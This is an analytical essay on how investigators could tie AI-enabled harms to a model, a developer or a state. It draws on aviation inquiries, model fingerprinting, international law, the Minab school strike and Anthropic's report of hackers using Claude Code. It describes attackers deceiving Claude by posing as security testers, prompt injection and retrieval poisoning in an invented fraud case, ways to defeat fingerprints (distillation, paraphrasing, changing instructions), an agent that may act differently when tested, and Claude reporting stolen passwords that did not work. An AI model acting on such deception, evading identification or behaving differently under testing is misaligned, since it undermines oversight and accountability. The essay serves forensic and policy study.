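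The appeal is still pending. According to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said on 5 November 2026 that it had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen. Earlier appeals give little guidance. *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*, a comment on the court's 2020 judgments about air restrictions on Qatar, says that the court had heard an appeal from the Council only once before, and both times the dispute was over jurisdiction. If the court upholds the decision on MH17, the Chicago Convention provides for ICAO's Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state in default, much as the OPCW suspended Syria's.

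### When the model works

Investigations under Annex 13 depend heavily on flight recorders. Airliners must carry them, they can survive most crashes, and pilots and airlines have little chance to alter them afterwards. But investigators can use them only if whoever recovers them hands them over. After a Soviet fighter destroyed Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, Soviet divers secretly recovered the recorders. ICAO wrote its first report without them, and its investigators did not receive the tapes until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An AI agent's logs could serve a similar purpose, but the company or government under suspicion might well hold the only copies.

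Investigators also benefit from having most of the physical evidence in one place, under the control of a state that wants to preserve it. In eastern Ukraine, armed groups controlled the wreckage of MH17, which lay scattered over dozens of square kilometres. The wreckage of PS752 was easy to reach, but Iran, the suspect, controlled it. Photographs, satellite images and recordings held in other countries can partly make up for this, as they did for MH17, but they usually show what hit an aircraft better than who gave the order.

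Investigators also depend on the manufacturer's cooperation, which they may not get when the harm was deliberate. After a crash, Boeing may hope that investigators will blame the pilot, but it also needs to know about any dangerous fault before another aircraft crashes. Almaz-Antey, which made the Buk missile that destroyed MH17, had no such reason to help identify it. The missile had worked as intended, and a finding against Russia could only make it harder for the company to get sanctions lifted.

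Finally, states cooperate because they expect the same help when their own aircraft crash abroad. Russia and five other former Soviet states appealed to this idea in the Interstate Aviation Committee's *On the Admissibility of Politicizing Air Accident and Incident Investigation*, a paper for ICAO's Assembly. They argued that refusing to collaborate violates the letter and spirit of the Chicago Convention. The principle is sound, though Russia fell well short of it in handling its radar data on MH17. Cooperating is immediately damaging for a government that has destroyed an airliner, while the benefit of another state's help after some future crash is distant and uncertain.

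These conditions may return if a state admits what its forces did. In July 1988 an American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States acknowledged this the same day and later gave ICAO's investigators the findings of the US Navy's own inquiry. It never accepted legal liability, though it paid compensation in 1996. The investigators depended heavily on the Navy's account, but they could still study why the ship's warnings had not reached the airliner's crew and recommend better coordination between military and civil controllers. A no-blame body for AI might work the same way after a military system failed and its government admitted the failure, but probably not after an attack that the government still denied.

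## What evidence can tie a harm to a particular AI model and developer?

An AI system has no standard equivalent of a flight recorder, and some of the best evidence of what it did may disappear within seconds. The victims, the operator, the hosting company and the developer each hold part of the remaining evidence, so investigators would need records from all of them after the hospital attack.

### What disappears first

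Investigators of computer crime collect the most fragile evidence first. They copy a computer's memory before its disk, for example, because the memory empties when someone switches the machine off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems. This table applies it to the hospitals:

| Evidence, most fragile first | What it could show | How investigators lose it |
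|---|---|---|
| Memory of the chips running the model | The calculations behind a particular output | New work overwrites it within or between requests |
| Context window, the text the model is working from | The agent's instructions and the documents it had just read | It goes when the request ends, unless someone logged it |
| Network traffic and tool calls (commands to other software) in transit | What the agent was sending to the hospitals' computers | Nobody was recording at the time |
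| Memory of the server running the agent | What the agent's software was doing | The server restarts |
| Logs of requests and replies | What the customer asked for and what the model answered | Nobody switched logging on, or the logs expired |
| Retrieval store, the documents the agent can search | False or malicious information that misled the agent | Someone adds, edits or removes documents |
| Saved record of the agent's actions and memory | The steps that led to the attack | The agent's software never saved it |
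| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Which model this is, and whether anyone altered it | The developer withdraws that version |
| Training data and records | Where a harmful behaviour came from | The developer does not share them |

With current tools, investigators have little hope of recovering the contents of the chips' memory unless someone set up the equipment to do so before the incident. They would usually begin with logs, if the operator kept any. Someone also has to know what to copy in the first few hours. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. Shared plans for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

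Weights and training records may last for years, but they usually stay with the developer, so the people harmed first often have the least chance of finding the cause. The hospitals would see only the commands that reached their servers, while the company in State A would have most of the evidence that could explain why the model sent them.

Ordinary business records can fill some of the gaps. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, notes that bills and usage records may be the only evidence when investigators can't access the model. An invoice for a burst of use on the night of the attack could link the firm in State B to a model before anyone had examined it. *FALC* advises investigators to start with documents, audits and version histories, and often to treat the model itself as a last resort, because nobody can reliably work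 out from a model's insides why it did something.

### Three investigators of one fraud

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can reach:

- **White-box access** covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer trained the model. The developer normally has it.
- **Grey-box access** covers logs, instructions, the retrieval store and tool calls, but not the weights. A business that uses another company's model normally has it.
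- **Black-box access** covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator usually starts with this.

Real access is often patchier. An investigator may get the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions.

To show why access matters, Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent a case in which a financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. The agent can search documents, read clients' histories and carry out transactions. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job), corrupted a document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in text that the agent read, which is called prompt injection. A model update or weak controls on transactions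 could also explain the agent's behaviour.

The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples and reports this with high confidence. The advice firm, with grey-box access, finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its controls on transactions ran as configured. This supports a medium-confidence finding about the firm's own system. The regulator, which sees only the agent's outputs, builds a substitute model that imitates the agent and shows a pattern of harmful advice. Its finding is low-confidence because it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the inputs people gave it, and because the provider has updated the model by then.

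These grades measure how much each investigator can see, but not how far anyone should trust that investigator. The provider in this example admits a fault in its own training data, but a real provider might blame the firm's documents, and neither the firm nor the regulator could easily prove it wrong. An international investigator would therefore want its own experts, or at least a laboratory that the provider does not pay, to examine the weights and training records.

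### Logs and replays

Log correlation means comparing different organisations' records of the same event. Suppose a hospital's server received an unusual command to delete patient files at 02:14:07, and the developer's log shows the model producing that command at 02:14:05 for a customer in State B. The two records support each other, because an intruder would have had to alter both to fake the match. The match is much weaker evidence if one clock was wrong, or if thousands of agents send the same command every night. The developer's log also identifies only an account, which a thief may have been using. If the attacker downloaded the model and ran it on private servers, the developer would have no log of the command.

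In a replay, investigators give the same version of the model the same context and see whether it does the same thing. This can separate causes quite well. For example, if the agent attacks only when a particular document is in its retrieval store, that document probably contributed to the attack. But a replay needs the original settings, documents and tools, and investigators can't safely run the agent on a working hospital's systems again. They would have to build a copy of those systems, and the agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

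Replays can also miss an attack by chance, because most models generate text partly at random. Suppose the model attacks in one run out of 50 under the original conditions. Investigators who replay the case 20 times have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attack (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). They would need roughly 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer could therefore run 20 replays in good faith, find nothing and wrongly announce that its model was not responsible. A replay that does produce an attack shows only that the model could have attacked the hospitals, not that it did.

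### Recognising a model

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour or internal workings that distinguishes it from other models. Black-box fingerprints are convenient because investigators need only the model's outputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says they are less reliable than white-box fingerprints, which use the model's internal workings, because outputs vary from run to run.

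Sometimes investigators have only text, such as a ransom note or a set of phishing emails. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell which of eight models from different families had written an answer. It was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. When they had the answers paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capital letters and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%. Related models were harder to tell apart. Given two models from Meta's Llama family, the program picked the right one 61% to 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

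Accuracy also depended on the task. It fell below 40% when the models had to rewrite a text or combine sources, which left them little freedom over wording. The commands an agent sends to a hospital server probably leave even less room for style, so text fingerprints may work better on an agent's emails than on the commands it uses in an attack.

Investigators can do more if they can send prompts to the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a way to identify altered copies of a model using specially designed prompts. It recognised more than 81% of the copies, with false matches below 1.5%. The copies had undergone further training or quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

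*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) reports much worse results for black-box tests on models that handle both images and text. When each test was set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, the best black-box test found 34% of altered copies. The paper's own white-box test, which measures how the model distributes its attention across an image, found 96% of altered copies and 95% of those that were fully fine-tuned.

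Distillation defeats most of these tests. A developer distils a model by training a new one, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may behave like its teacher without containing any of its weights. On distilled models, the older tests detected almost nothing, even with white-box access. Huang and colleagues designed a new test that measures how likely the suspected teacher would be to produce the student's outputs, and compares this with the same measurement for unrelated models, across 200 queries. It identified 33% of students.

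| Test | What investigators need | Right answers | False matches, or the score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modarres and colleagues: eight families | Text | 81% | 12.5% by guessing |
| The same, after paraphrasing and removing formatting | Text | 56% | 12.5% by guessing |
| The same program on pairs of Llama models | Text | 61–72% | 50% by guessing |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*: altered copies | Answers to chosen prompts | Over 81% | Under 1.5% |
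| Huang and colleagues: altered copies, best black-box test | Answers to chosen prompts | 34% | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues: altered copies, best white-box test | The model's internals | 96% | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues: distilled models, older tests | Answers or internals | 0–2% | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues: distilled models, new test | Answers, plus the suspected teacher's probabilities | 33% | 1% |

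The test catches only a third of students, but a match is still worth following up because it is about 33 times as likely for a real student as for an unrelated model. A failure to match is very weak evidence that a model is not a student, since two-thirds of real students also fail. The detection rate fell to between 10% and 19% when the researchers changed the student's standing instructions, gave it documents to consult or altered how randomly it chose words. An operator who wanted to hide a model's origin could easily do any of these.

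Many tests identify a family of models rather than a specific model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports correctly tracing all 76 altered models to their origins, but the only possible answers were six base families. *Stemma* (2026) counts a match as correct if the two models belong to the same group of related models, and *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes distinguishing between related models as an unsolved problem. Identifying the family may be enough for a company that wants to know whether someone copied its base model, but not for an investigator who has to name the model behind an attack.

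### How much is a match worth?

Suppose, for illustration, that a fingerprint test identifies the right model 95% of the time and falsely matches any given wrong model 1% of the time. Investigators have 200 equally likely candidate models, and the test matches the agent from the hospital attack to State A's model. The probability that the agent used State A's model is then about 32%, though many people would put it at 95% or higher.

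To see why, imagine 20,000 such attacks, 100 by each of the 200 models. The test correctly matches 95 of the 100 attacks by State A's model. The other 199 models carried out 19,900 attacks, and the test wrongly matches 1% of those to State A's model, which makes 199. So there are 294 matches, and only 95 of them are right:

95 ÷ (95 + 199) ≈ 32%

Now suppose investigators run another test that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. It confirms about 90 of the 95 correct matches and only about 2 of the 199 false ones:

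90 ÷ (90 + 2) ≈ 98%

The jump to 98% depends on the tests making different mistakes, and shared ancestry can prevent that. Suppose two of the other 199 models come from the same base model as State A's, and that they are the source of all the false matches. Each test always mistakes these two for State A's model and never mistakes any other, so its overall rate of false matches is still 1%. Their 200 attacks pass the first test, and all 200 pass the next one as well:

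90 ÷ (90 + 200) ≈ 31%

The extra test has added nothing. Investigators could be certain of the model family and still have less than one chance in three of naming the right member. They should therefore find out how often a test confuses the suspect model with its closest relatives, which an average over unrelated models does not measure.

Other evidence can help more than another fingerprint. If invoices and network records had already narrowed the 200 candidates to five unrelated models, a single match would have about a 96% chance of being correct. This assumes that the list includes the right model, and Modarres and colleagues note that their own test makes the same assumption. But a criminal group or an intelligence service might well use a private model that no investigator has on file.

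### Planted marks, weights and training data

Developers can also mark their models on purpose. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes the usual distinction between a fingerprint, which comes from a model's natural characteristics, and a watermark, which someone deliberately adds to the model's outputs or the way it generates them.

One common watermark works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. A secret key divides the possible tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model picks green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. If the lists are equal in size, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But the signal is weak in a short text, and rewriting can remove it. Anyone running the model on their own servers may be able to switch the watermark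 off, and someone who steals the key could fake it to frame the developer.

Some marks can survive further training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models still carried the identifying signals planted in their weights after fine-tuning on two datasets. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a watermark designed to pass from a teacher model to student models trained on its outputs. In one comparison, it cut the expected false positive rate from 9% to 1% at equal output quality. Such a watermark would help State A's company show that somebody had copied its model. It would be poor evidence against the company itself, however, because a student may carry its teacher's watermark even if the teacher's developer had nothing to do with the student.

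Comparing weights is simpler when investigators have both files. If the two files have the same cryptographic hash, the models are identical for practical purposes. If most of the weights are nearly the same, almost certainly one model derives from the other or both derive from the same parent model. Investigators can also compare the model on the firm's server with the version the developer released, to find out whether anyone altered or replaced it. But the comparison may show that millions of weights changed without showing what the changes do, and it cannot detect distillation.

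To trace behaviour back to training data, experts estimate which examples most influenced a particular output. The surest check would be to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. That would usually cost far too much for a large model, so experts rely on approximations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that these depend on assumptions and that outsiders may struggle to reproduce them. Given these limits, the provider's "high confidence" in the case they describe seems slightly too strong.

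Even correctly tracing a harm to a model does not establish its developer's intent. Staeves and colleagues explain that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a characteristic was deliberate or accidental. If State A's model learned to break into servers from security manuals, its developer may have wanted a good assistant for defenders. An email discussing a plan to train the model for attacks would be much stronger evidence of intent than the manuals.

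### A signed record of the version

Many of these techniques are substitutes for a record that nobody made at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing record model version attestation. It would tie an output to the exact model version, settings and documents behind it, with a reliable time. It could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the server calculates a hash of the model's weights and settings.
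2. For each request, it adds hashes of the context, the retrieved documents and the output, along with the time.
3. A secure chip signs the record with a key that the operator cannot copy.
4. The server sends the signed record to an independent organisation, so that nobody can quietly delete it.

A hash does not reveal the file, so the developer could keep its weights secret until an investigation began. Investigators could then check whether the model they received was the one in use on the night of the attack, which the regulator in the financial case could not do.

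Some of the necessary hardware exists. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protected areas of AI chips fourth in importance, mainly as a way to prevent theft of model weights. The same hardware can sign records of the software it is running, but a signed record proves only what the chip measured. It would not show who typed an instruction, and an attacker running a downloaded model would not use the system. Signed records would help most with companies that want to be able to prove their innocence.

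### The right model, the wrong culprit

Even if investigators are certain that the agent ran on State A's model, its developer may not be to blame. The same command to delete patient files could have at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fault | Asked to free up disk space, the model deleted whatever it could reach | Replays of harmless requests, and the developer's earlier test results |
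| Operator's error | The firm had a legitimate maintenance job but let the agent delete files without a person's approval | Settings, contracts and staff training records |
| Tampering | An outsider hid instructions in a document or replaced the model | The saved context, or weights that differ from the released version |
| User's intent | Someone at the firm told the agent to attack | Instructions, messages and payments |

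A fingerprint cannot distinguish these explanations, except perhaps when someone has replaced the model. Connecting the firm's employee to a government would take more evidence. There may also have been no attack, since a model that works as designed can still produce a harmful result.

Staeves and colleagues judge that existing methods can usually establish what an agent did, but that investigators need new methods to link its actions to a particular user's instruction. This link gets harder to establish as agents work longer on their own. If an employee writes "get us the contract" and the agent sabotages a competitor six hours and 4,000 steps later, people will still disagree about whether the employee asked for it, even if the log is complete.

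Several explanations for a harm can be true at once. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car's records showed that its system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The driver had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both the driver and the company.

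The board could do this because it had the records. Staeves and colleagues found 30 kinds of evidence related to the AI system in the 44 items in the board's public file. Only four were sensor data or outputs from the car, which showed what it had done. The other 26 were documents such as technical descriptions, audits, training procedures and rules about phones and fatigue, which helped to show what the company should have done to prevent the harm.

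### The school in Minab

The missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, shows how little outsiders can establish without such records. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. At least 123 children died, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

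Within 24 hours, American and Israeli forces had hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, intelligence and command software from the American company Palantir, as O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports. It is much less clear what Maven contributed to the decision to hit the school. The published accounts emphasise different causes:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.
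- Outlook India reports that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. It also gives Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.
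- Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended, though this was a general judgement about the campaign.

All of these could be true. If the military's database still described the school as part of a base, software that worked perfectly could have recommended it and an officer could have approved it. But "recommended" could mean that Maven picked the building out of an image, moved it up an existing list or simply displayed an entry that an analyst had made years earlier. Blame would fall mainly on the software's makers if Maven picked out the building, but on the people who kept the database if Maven only displayed an old entry.

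The missiles might have hit the school even without the AI, because human analysts working from the same outdated record might have chosen the same target. On the other hand, they might have taken longer and noticed a playground in a recent photograph. To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need at least:

- the history of the site's entry in the database, including who last checked it
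- Maven's log of the recommendation, with the date of the images behind it
- the versions of the software and of any AI model inside it
- a record of what the approving officer saw and how long the officer spent on it

Commercial satellite images can show when the site changed, and missile fragments can help to identify the weapon. Neither can show what was on the officer's screen, and the developer may not know either. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic's white-box access to Claude does not give it access to the military's logs.

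The Pentagon presumably has many of these records. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Much of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and retellings have made their account sound more certain than it is. For example, the headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI as a cause, although the article also lists old intelligence and staff cuts.

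Outsiders have still reached conclusions about the strike itself. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American attack was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. Investigators can make a finding about the United States before questions about Maven are answered, because a military is responsible for its own missiles whichever software helped to aim them. They would need the logs to make a finding about Palantir or the maker of a model inside its software. If the Pentagon publishes only a summary, other governments and the children's families will not be able to check its answer.

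## What evidence can tie an AI-enabled act to a state?

Nobody needed Maven's logs to tie the Minab strike to a state, but the hospital attack is harder to attribute. Investigators might prove that the agent ran on State A's model and that the firm in State B operated it, and still have no evidence connecting the attack to State C. They would need that evidence and a rule about which connections are enough to attribute the attack to that state.

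The rules on state responsibility come mainly from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts accept most of them as customary law. A state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The need for a breach matters in spying cases because international law does not clearly forbid espionage in peacetime.

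### When an act counts as a state's own

Under Article 4, any act of a state's organs, which include its army, ministries and intelligence services, is an act of the state. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when those organs exceed their orders. If State C's intelligence service ran the agent itself, investigators would not have to name the officer in charge or show that anyone had approved the deletion of patient files.

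*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state's responsibility for an act does not change because a machine carried it out. But the paper also proposes treaty language that would excuse a state if its system had met a standard of human control and then acted outside its programmed limits. This seems a step backwards, because a state is already responsible for soldiers who disobey orders, and it is hard to see why it should be responsible for less when it uses software.

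Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets and plan their operations. The court held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

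Nicaragua won on other points. The United States was responsible for mines in Nicaraguan harbours, because its personnel had paid and directly instructed the people who laid them. It had also broken international law by arming and training the contras. A government might therefore break the law by giving a criminal group a powerful model for use against foreign hospitals, even if the attack itself could not be legally attributed to that government.

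In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the *Tadić* case, requiring only that a state have "overall control" of an organised armed group. The International Law Commission kept to the stricter test of effective control, as did the International Court of Justice in 2007. The choice of test could decide the hospital case. If State C had financed the firm and helped to plan its work in general, it might have overall control but not effective control. If an officer of State C had told the firm to attack those four hospitals, the instruction would be enough to attribute the attack to State C under either test.

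Instructions to an agent are often vaguer than that. Suppose the officer asked the firm for patient records, and the agent deleted the originals after copying them. The Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. To answer that, investigators would need to know how much the people involved had decided before the agent started. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) needed the same information to determine when a civilian who launches an autonomous cyberattack is taking a direct part in a war. It found that existing technical tools for AI governance neither log nor report how much people decided beforehand.

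The line between volunteers and the state can be blurred, as it is with Ukraine's volunteer hackers. In February 2022 a government minister publicly called for recruits to the IT Army, whose Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Saito and colleagues write that administrators post targets two or three times a week and that an in-house team probably has links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence services. If those administrators act for the government, a volunteer who attacks a posted target is arguably following a state's instructions. An attack would be much harder to classify if the volunteer's AI agent picked a different target by itself.

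### What a state owes for its territory

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was liable although nobody had proved that it laid the mines, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. Lawyers call this the duty of due diligence. State B would breach this duty if it knew that the firm was attacking hospitals and could reasonably have stopped the attacks, but did nothing. The duty does not require a state to prevent every attack, and breaching it does not make the attack an act of the state.

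Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does. The United States and Britain doubt that states have accepted it as law there.

State A is in a better position than State B. The company that built the model is not an organ of the state, and State A did not tell it what to do with the model. A licence or safety inspection would not change that, nor would state ownership alone. If a state were responsible for misuse of any model built on its territory, the United States would be responsible for a large share of the world's AI misuse, and China would be responsible for anything done with a freely downloadable Chinese model. Hosting the attack's servers would not make the attack State A's own either, though State A might have to act once it learned that the attack was running through a data centre on its territory.

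### Three levels of attribution

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a framework that divides the attribution of an AI-initiated cyber operation into three levels:

- **Technical attribution** establishes which state's system acted. Malik and colleagues look for several independent markers, such as reused code, shared servers and timing, none of which would be enough alone.
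- **Operational attribution** establishes who deployed the system. The proof is a record of the authorisation that identifies the unit or commander.
- **Command attribution** establishes whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another. Malik and colleagues apply the levels to three operations. Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to 65 countries in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Hackers known as Volt Typhoon got into American infrastructure and stayed there for years.

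| Operation | Suspected state | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | United States and Israel | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya (2017) | Russia | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | China | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The legal position is stronger than it looks in the table. For NotPetya, Malik and colleagues rely on an American indictment from October 2020, which charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and cited reused code and overlapping servers. They call the operational level undocumented because no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. But Article 4 does not require that record. If GRU officers released NotPetya as part of their work, Russia is responsible, regardless of who authorised it. The main weakness is that the indictment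 is an accusation that has not been tested at trial.

Command attribution concerns the criminal responsibility of individual commanders. Malik and colleagues take the test from the statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, so investigators don't need it to hold a state responsible. A prosecutor would need it and would find it difficult to meet, because the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in the *Blaškić* case that a commander's awareness of some risk was not enough for guilt. The International Criminal Court's standard, "should have known", is broader, but an autonomous system may do its damage before the commander receives any warning.

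Two of the technical grades are also open to doubt. Malik and colleagues treat it as confirmed by Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet. Snowden said so in an interview, other accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, and neither government has admitted it. Most historians accept that evidence, but a court might require stronger evidence. Malik and colleagues also describe Volt Typhoon's movement through American networks as AI-driven, but American agencies had described people typing commands and using tools already on the victims' computers. The technical grade is weak because those methods left few distinctive traces.

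### Records that stay secret

Governments rarely publish the order to deploy a cyber weapon, the contract with a front company, or the intercepted call that exposed an operation. Often they don't show such evidence even to their own parliaments. Malik and colleagues examined the committees that oversee intelligence or defence in six democracies and concluded that at most one, in the United States, could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation before or while it runs. British law bars the committee from examining ongoing operations. Australian law bars it from examining particular operations, whatever their date, and French law does the same and also excludes the instructions behind them. Even in the United States, the military can cover a quarter's offensive cyber operations in a single briefing.

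Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. Foreign investigators would not see the notice, but somebody outside the government would know that a record existed. For now, the authorisation may surface only after a government falls, as papers about chemical weapons did in Syria. Investigators therefore must rely mostly on traces outside the suspected state, many of which AI companies hold.

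### Anthropic's accusation against China

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the authorities. In November it publicly attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

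According to Anthropic, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers deceived Claude by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only activity on Claude.

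The report described the hackers' methods at length but did not explain why Anthropic blamed China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that it also left the 30 targets unnamed. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Each has at least one other possible explanation:

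| Klein's reason | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers | Someone else copied, rented or hijacked them |
| The targets suited China's Ministry of State Security | Criminals and other spies also want data from banks and technology companies |
| The hackers mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off | So do private contractors, and an imitator could keep the same hours |
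| They appeared to stop work on a Chinese holiday | Most people in China had the same day off |

The working hours and the holiday suggest where the hackers lived, but not who employed them. The overlap with earlier state hackers is probably the best of the four reasons, and also the one outsiders most need data to check. Klein said there was more evidence, which Anthropic could not disclose.

### What the critics wanted

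Outside experts mainly asked for indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file hashes that help others look for the same intruder on their own systems. Investigators usually publish them, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. Private sharing helps defenders but not a government deciding whether to accuse China.

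Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for going public but wanted to see prompts, samples of code and failures, some of which would have shown how much the AI had contributed. An error in Anthropic's online summary suggests why outsiders need such records. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic deserves credit for the quick correction, but hardly anyone else had the logs that would have exposed the mistake.

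Two critics raised the question of motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him, The Stack reported. LeCun worked for a competitor, and a company can benefit from an accusation even if it is true. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model that was likely to catch them when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Her doubt was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has caught many other groups, including suspected Russian spies, taking the same risk, and the Chinese hackers may just have wanted a good tool.

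China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know the details, called such accusations groundless and objected to "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). His criticism was reasonable given the published evidence, but China had done no better. A month earlier, its Ministry of State Security had accused the American National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post, according to Fortune (2025).

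### How the wording changed

In its summary, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In December 2025 Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Congress under oath that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of that hearing, shows that the senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, also treated Chinese state sponsorship as established. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The change may be only a difference in style, but the company's statements now express three levels of certainty, and a diplomat could cite any of them.

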